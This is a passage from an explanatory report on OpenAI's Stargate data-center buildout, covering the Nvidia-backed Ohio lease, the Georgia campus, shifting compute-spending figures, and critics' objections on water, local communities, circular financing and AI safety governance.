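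Oracle reassured lenders at Abilene by signing the lease. In Ohio, OpenAI itself is the tenant, and Nvidia reassures lenders with a backstop of up to $105 billion.

SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the construction risk, because OpenAI pays only as completed capacity becomes available and Nvidia's guarantee applies only to buildings that are ready for service. If a power plant is late, neither company owes rent on an unfinished building.

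Once a building is ready, Nvidia takes on much of the risk that OpenAI can't pay for it. Nvidia's guarantee applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or if it fails to make its payments, according to Nvidia's securities filing, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Nvidia can then take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, or start a sale. It generally owes the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever the new tenant or buyer pays. The guarantee lasts up to 20 years but ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

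Nvidia could lose at most $105 billion on the guarantee, and it may never pay anything. Its actual investment is $1.5 billion for a stake in SB Energy. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia would probably also be paying at a bad time, because a slump that ruined OpenAI could easily reduce both the rent other tenants would offer and demand for Nvidia's chips.

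Nvidia's backstop is limited to land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, and the company has only an option on the other 3.75 GW (Nvidia, 2026). The campus will also need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deutscher (2026). In August, neither OpenAI nor Nvidia said who would buy them. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion before settling on the smaller one.

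### The Georgia campus and the outlook for 2027

The Ohio lease is consistent with the Financial Times' account that OpenAI has given up owning data centers, but the company's plans in Georgia are not. In July 2026 OpenAI announced Project Camellia, a campus in Effingham County that it is designing and developing itself. Georgia Power will supply 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, under a 25-year agreement that lets the utility cut deliveries by up to 1 GW when demand is high. OpenAI has secured approval for the power deal, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center*.

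w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) gives two prices: $20 billion from the county and more than $30 billion from Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute strategy. Both probably leave out most of the chips, since 3.2 GW at Epoch's usual cost would come to about $96 billion. OpenAI had not chosen a finance or development partner when it announced the project. In OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), it said that the design, financing and operating model all needed significant work. Georgia could therefore still turn into another lease.

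Neither campus will supply computing before 2028. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its 2027 capacity expectations after the US elections. The article is thin evidence for such a large decision. OpenAI had forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. By Epoch's dates, Abilene, Lordstown and the first three Shackelford buildings would have only about 1.5 GW of IT power at the end of 2027. Some buildings at the other sites may open before then, but OpenAI would still have to get most of the forecast capacity from elsewhere.

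### How much OpenAI plans to spend

Reports of OpenAI's planned spending range from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, partly because they cover different years. The oldest figure, $1.4 trillion, comes from Altman's plan for computing spending over eight years, which the bank HSBC took to mean by 2033, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, a source told Reuters that OpenAI was targeting about $600 billion in total compute spending through 2030 (*OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*, 2026).

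OpenAI's average planned compute spending fell by about a third, from $175 billion a year to $120 billion. The totals compared in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* make the cut look like more than half, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, because the newer total covers only 2026 to 2030, about three fewer years than the older one.

Most of that cut soon disappeared. In July the Wall Street Journal reported a projection of about $750 billion through 2030, which Quartz (2026) attributes to new deals with cloud providers. An investor presentation that month put compute spending at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If that figure also covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $171 billion a year, almost the same as the annual average under the original $1.4 trillion plan. HSBC's earlier estimate of $792 billion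 from late 2025 to 2030 was closer to both July figures than OpenAI's February target was.

The $665 billion figure comes from *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026), a June article about OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock-market listing. The figure most likely overlaps heavily with the other totals, so adding them together would count the same spending twice.

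OpenAI does not have this money yet. It forecasts negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Investors or lenders would have to cover that gap, and customers would have to pay the rest.

These totals also measure something different from the original $500 billion, which the joint venture planned to invest in infrastructure. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of quarterly capital spending. Those figures suggest that most of its compute spending is rent and cloud bills.

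## Objections to the buildout and the replies

### Karen Hao and growth as a choice

The journalist Karen Hao, who first profiled OpenAI in 2020, made the best-known case against this kind of growth in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that OpenAI chose to grow this way. She told Democracy Now! that its executives decided within a year and a half of founding the company that they "had to" scale up to lead the field, although there were many other ways to make progress. She compares the AI companies to colonial empires because they take land, energy and water from communities, take the work of artists and writers for training data, and rely on cheap labor. OpenAI's contractors in Kenya paid workers a few dollars an hour to sort violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it, and Hao says the work traumatized them.

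In the New York Times essay *Silicon Valley Is at an Inflection Point*, Hao (2025) compared the four-year, $500 billion Stargate plan with the Apollo program, which cost about $300 billion in today's dollars over 13 years. Hao called the announcement "just one signal" that the Trump administration would give the industry new power. Another was a provision in a House bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate later struck out. The Apollo comparison takes the January 2025 promise at face value. Epoch AI estimates that the seven US sites will cost a little less than Apollo did, and the companies have yet to spend most of that.

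In Oman Observer's *Karen explores AI's role in modern imperialism* (2025), Hao says that OpenAI drafted plans for 5 GW supercomputers, each using as much power as New York City does on average. The figure matches the 2024 supercomputer plan, and the comparison is about right, since the city's average demand is roughly half its 11 GW peak. She also cites a McKinsey estimate that data centers could add two to six times California's annual energy use to the world's grids within five years. Stargate would be a small part of that. Even if its seven sites ran at their full 9 GW all year, they would use about 79 terawatt-hours, less than a third of California's electricity.

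OpenAI replies that people want more AI than it can supply. According to OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), demand has grown as models have become more efficient, because people can afford to use them on more problems. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* argues that more computing will also make AI cheaper and keep the United States at the forefront of the technology.

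Demand has grown. In mid-2025 Hao said that AI had had a "middling economic impact", and OpenAI was expecting about $13 billion of revenue that year. By March 2026 OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month, nearly double that rate. But this growth doesn't really answer Hao's objection, because a popular product can still burden people who had no say in it. And if efficiency increases total demand, as OpenAI says, more efficient chips won't reduce the industry's need for land and power.

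Governments could have chosen to limit the growth in computing, and the AI companies could have agreed to limit it, but OpenAI could not have stopped it alone. More computing kept producing better models, so a company that refused to scale would probably have fallen behind.

### The water dispute

Hao's main example of water use was a data center that Google, not OpenAI, proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago, Chile. She wrote in her book that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents. The blogger Andy Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, pointed out that this would mean each resident used about 0.2 liters a day, a tenth of what a person needs to drink.

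The mistake came from a Chilean government document that labeled cubic meters as liters, understating the residents' water use by a factor of 1,000. Hao (2025) confirmed this in December and took full responsibility. She had repeated the wrong figure on Democracy Now! earlier in the year. Google's filing gave a figure of 169 liters a second for the data center, or 5.33 billion liters a year, while the residents used 5.10 billion. The book now says only that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

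Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 liters, which is the most Google would be allowed to draw. Masley found that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same limit and used only about 20% of it. At that rate, the Chilean site would use about a fifth as much water as the residents of Cerrillos, or 3% of what the wider municipal system supplies. Hao prefers the maximum because researchers have not agreed on how far below it to estimate use at proposed sites, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, for 48% more at three existing data centers. Hao's "could use" is accurate, but Masley's figure is probably closer to what the site would use.

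Masley's other main criticism was of the book's claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Its source, a study from the University of California, Riverside, gave that range for withdrawals, meaning all the water taken from rivers and other sources. Power plants withdraw most of that water and then return it. The study's figure for consumption, the water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. Hao changed "consume" to "use", and Masley praised both corrections.

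Masley also thinks the chapter's comparison with colonialism fails if a data center doesn't harm the local water supply and brings in taxes. Part of Hao's case doesn't depend on the water figure. Residents in Chile told her they believed Google paid its taxes elsewhere, and they objected to having no say. They held up the project for four to five years and won seats in government talks about data centers.

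OpenAI answers objections about water use by saying that all its Stargate campuses use closed-loop cooling or other low-water designs. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which they have to keep replacing. A closed loop instead recirculates the same liquid, which carries heat from the chips to outdoor equipment that releases the heat into the air. OpenAI cites the mayor of Abilene, who said the site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day, or about 0.14% of the city's annual use. This figure is a projection, but closed-loop cooling makes very low water use plausible.

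Closed-loop cooling doesn't reduce the water that power plants use. According to Masley's reading of the Riverside study, only about 15% of the water that AI consumes in the United States evaporates at data centers. A closed loop can therefore save at most about 15% of an average site's total water use, and usually less, because cooling without evaporation tends to take more electricity.

The water saving is still useful in dry places because the water would otherwise come from the local supply. The campaign group MediaJustice (2025) points out that four of the seven US sites are in the Southwest. Nationally, data centers use little water. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that all US data centers, most of which were not running AI, consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023.

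### The host communities

For people living near the sites, power is probably a bigger problem than water. Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran in Abilene, can see the site's ten gas turbines from inside her home. "We're trapped here," she says in Floodlight's *How the AI boom is powered by legal loopholes and secret deals*. The developers want to expand the plant. Texas Observer's *In Abilene, Stargate Project Puts AI Boom Ahead of Human Health* objects on health grounds, which closed-loop cooling does not address. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reports that residents also worry about giving up billions in taxes for few permanent jobs.

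The board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for the project in September 2025. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled and let construction go ahead. Protesters were still rallying there in July 2026. Lordstown, Ohio, banned data centers, though Epoch AI expects the Stargate site there to open in March 2027.

Electricity bills affect many more people. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center normally recovers the cost from all its customers, so households can pay for capacity they don't use. They may also have to pay if the developer cancels after the utility has started building.

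National opinion has turned against the buildout. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. In a Pew survey published in March, Americans were much more likely to call data centers bad than good for home energy costs, the environment and nearby quality of life. Local resistance has blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion. Altman acknowledged the opposition, telling Time, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least."

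Only 8% of the opponents live near a data center, so most of them are not reacting to noise or turbines next door. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*, recorded in May 2026, Hao argued that data centers have become a physical symbol of inequality because they raise utility prices for struggling families and make billionaires richer. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a similar point after the November elections, saying that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control. If they are right, cheaper power and quieter fans won't be enough to win people over.

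In the November elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. They backed restrictions or rejected pro-development proposals in all but one, according to *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026). These measures are not a fair sample of the country, because they tend to appear where opponents have already organized. But the Democrats also won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-center construction, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). Texas, which has three of the seven Stargate sites, elected a governor who had promised to freeze data centers.

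In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site so that its operations wouldn't raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin, its developer partners would pay for all of the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan, the utility would supply the site from existing resources, and the project would pay for new batteries. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy would build enough generation and storage to supply most of the site's power. Dedicated power plants can protect neighbors from higher bills, but plants that burn gas, as at Abilene, expose them to pollution.

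The November pledge came two days after the elections, although OpenAI said it had been working on the pledge before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). The pledge is more specific and commits OpenAI to publish construction plans and noise studies, report its water and electricity use, and stop requiring officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before talks. OpenAI also promises financial guarantees to protect other electricity customers if it delays or cancels a project.

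But the November pledge covers only future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). That excludes all seven existing sites and the 8 GW Ohio campus, which SB Energy will own. Of the announced projects, only the Georgia campus seems likely to qualify, and OpenAI has not settled who will finance and operate it. OpenAI has promised $80 million there on top of its taxes, including $4.8 million for free school meals. The $80 million is less than 0.3% of the campus's $30 billion price.

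Residents at the existing sites therefore have to rely on the January pledge, which is vaguer and depends largely on OpenAI's partners. OpenAI has also asked lawmakers to limit nondisclosure agreements and make all data-center developers pay their own electricity costs. Such laws would protect far more people than the company's promises because they would apply no matter who owned the buildings.

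### Suppliers that finance their customer

Musk complained in 2025 that Stargate's investors didn't have the money. Financial critics now worry more about where the money comes from. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of OpenAI, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI followed this pattern. AMD went further and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing as it installs AMD's chips.

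The objection resurfaced over the Ohio campus in July 2026, when International Business Times' *OpenAI Wants To Lease a Massive New Data Center* (2026) relayed a report of the backstop talks. Nvidia has since agreed to guarantee the rent on buildings that will house its own chips. The telecoms boom of the 1990s is a worrying precedent, because equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, then took heavy losses when those customers failed.

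Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of OpenAI's harshest critics, argued in *OpenAI Is a Systemic Risk to the Tech Industry* (2025) that OpenAI's finances put many other companies at risk. OpenAI loses money and has to keep raising more, while SoftBank, Oracle, CoreWeave and Crusoe have made large commitments that depend on its survival. If investors stop funding OpenAI, these partners could be left with debts and half-finished buildings.

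He has a strong case on the numbers. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly four times its expected revenue for 2025. Spending under its highest July projection would average about 13 times that revenue a year through 2030. The consultancy Bain estimated that the whole industry would fall $800 billion short of the annual revenue it needed by 2030 to pay for its computing (reported in Oreskovic, 2025).

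OpenAI's Sachin Katti disagrees, telling Time in August 2026, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more." OpenAI says it still doesn't have enough computing power, which would mean it is turning away work it could sell. It also argues that it needs partners because no single company could build on this scale. But Katti has an interest in defending the purchases, and unmet demand at today's prices doesn't show that customers would pay enough to cover the full cost.

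The technology analyst Ben Thompson offered a more independent defense in *The Benefits of Bubbles* (2025), arguing that even a bubble can leave useful things behind, as the railway and telecoms booms did, and that new power plants and chip factories could outlast this one. That would not help investors who lost money, and it applies to only part of the spending. At Abilene, the buildings account for a little over a third of the estimated cost, and most of the rest went to chips and other equipment that will lose value much faster.

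Circular deals don't prove there is a bubble, because a supplier can sensibly invest in a growing customer as long as people outside these deals eventually pay. AI companies' revenue shows that many already do. Still, the deals make sales figures a less reliable guide to demand, and they would cause Nvidia to lose money in several ways at once if OpenAI failed. The critics are probably right that the commitments are fragile, but OpenAI's ability to pay depends mostly on its revenue over the next few years, which neither side can know.

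### AI safety

Other critics worry that the buildout might succeed and lead to dangerous AI. The seven Stargate sites would have about 1,800 times as much computing power as the cluster that trained GPT-4, enough to train much larger models or run huge numbers of AI agents.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the argument using OpenAI's own words in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024). Altman had written in 2023 that it would be safer to develop AGI soon, while there was less of a "compute overhang", meaning a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to much better use after a discovery. If millions of chips were already installed, companies could use a breakthrough in how to build AI almost at once instead of having to make more hardware first, which would leave less time to notice problems. Lovely was writing about Altman's plan to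 raise trillions for chip factories, but the same reasoning applies to Stargate.

The usual reply is that OpenAI uses its chips as soon as it gets them, so capabilities should rise gradually rather than jump. This is only partly convincing, because most of those chips may be serving customers, and a company could move them to training or AI research within days if it had a good enough reason.

The other worry is a race, which Kahn had in mind when he compared Stargate with the Star Wars missile shield. A company that fears losing has less time for safety testing. Aschenbrenner accepted that there would be a race and wanted the United States to win it by a wide margin, because the lead would leave time to work on safety. For the same reason, he opposed building the clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, which might steal the models or seize the machines. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE less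 than a year later. His argument supports building in Texas, but only if the leader would slow down to work on safety, and competition among American companies makes that less likely.

One safety advantage of large sites is that they are hard to hide. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can regulate chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. In *Energy suck*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) posted images from the public Sentinel-2 satellites showing just over a month of construction at Stargate's Abilene site. Epoch AI tracks all seven of Stargate's US sites from outside. If governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, they would at least know where to send inspectors.

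Satellite images would not remove the need for inspectors, because they can show chillers and roofs but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering questions. Even the amount of equipment running is uncertain, as Epoch's early overestimate for Abilene showed. Companies could also split a training run among several smaller sites.

Visibility also helps less in enforcing a stricter limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no one should have more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. Satellite images show the Abilene site, but they would not reveal eight chips in a closet. The buildout could also make any limit harder to adopt, since OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease in Ohio and its partners have borrowed heavily on the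 assumption that it will keep growing.
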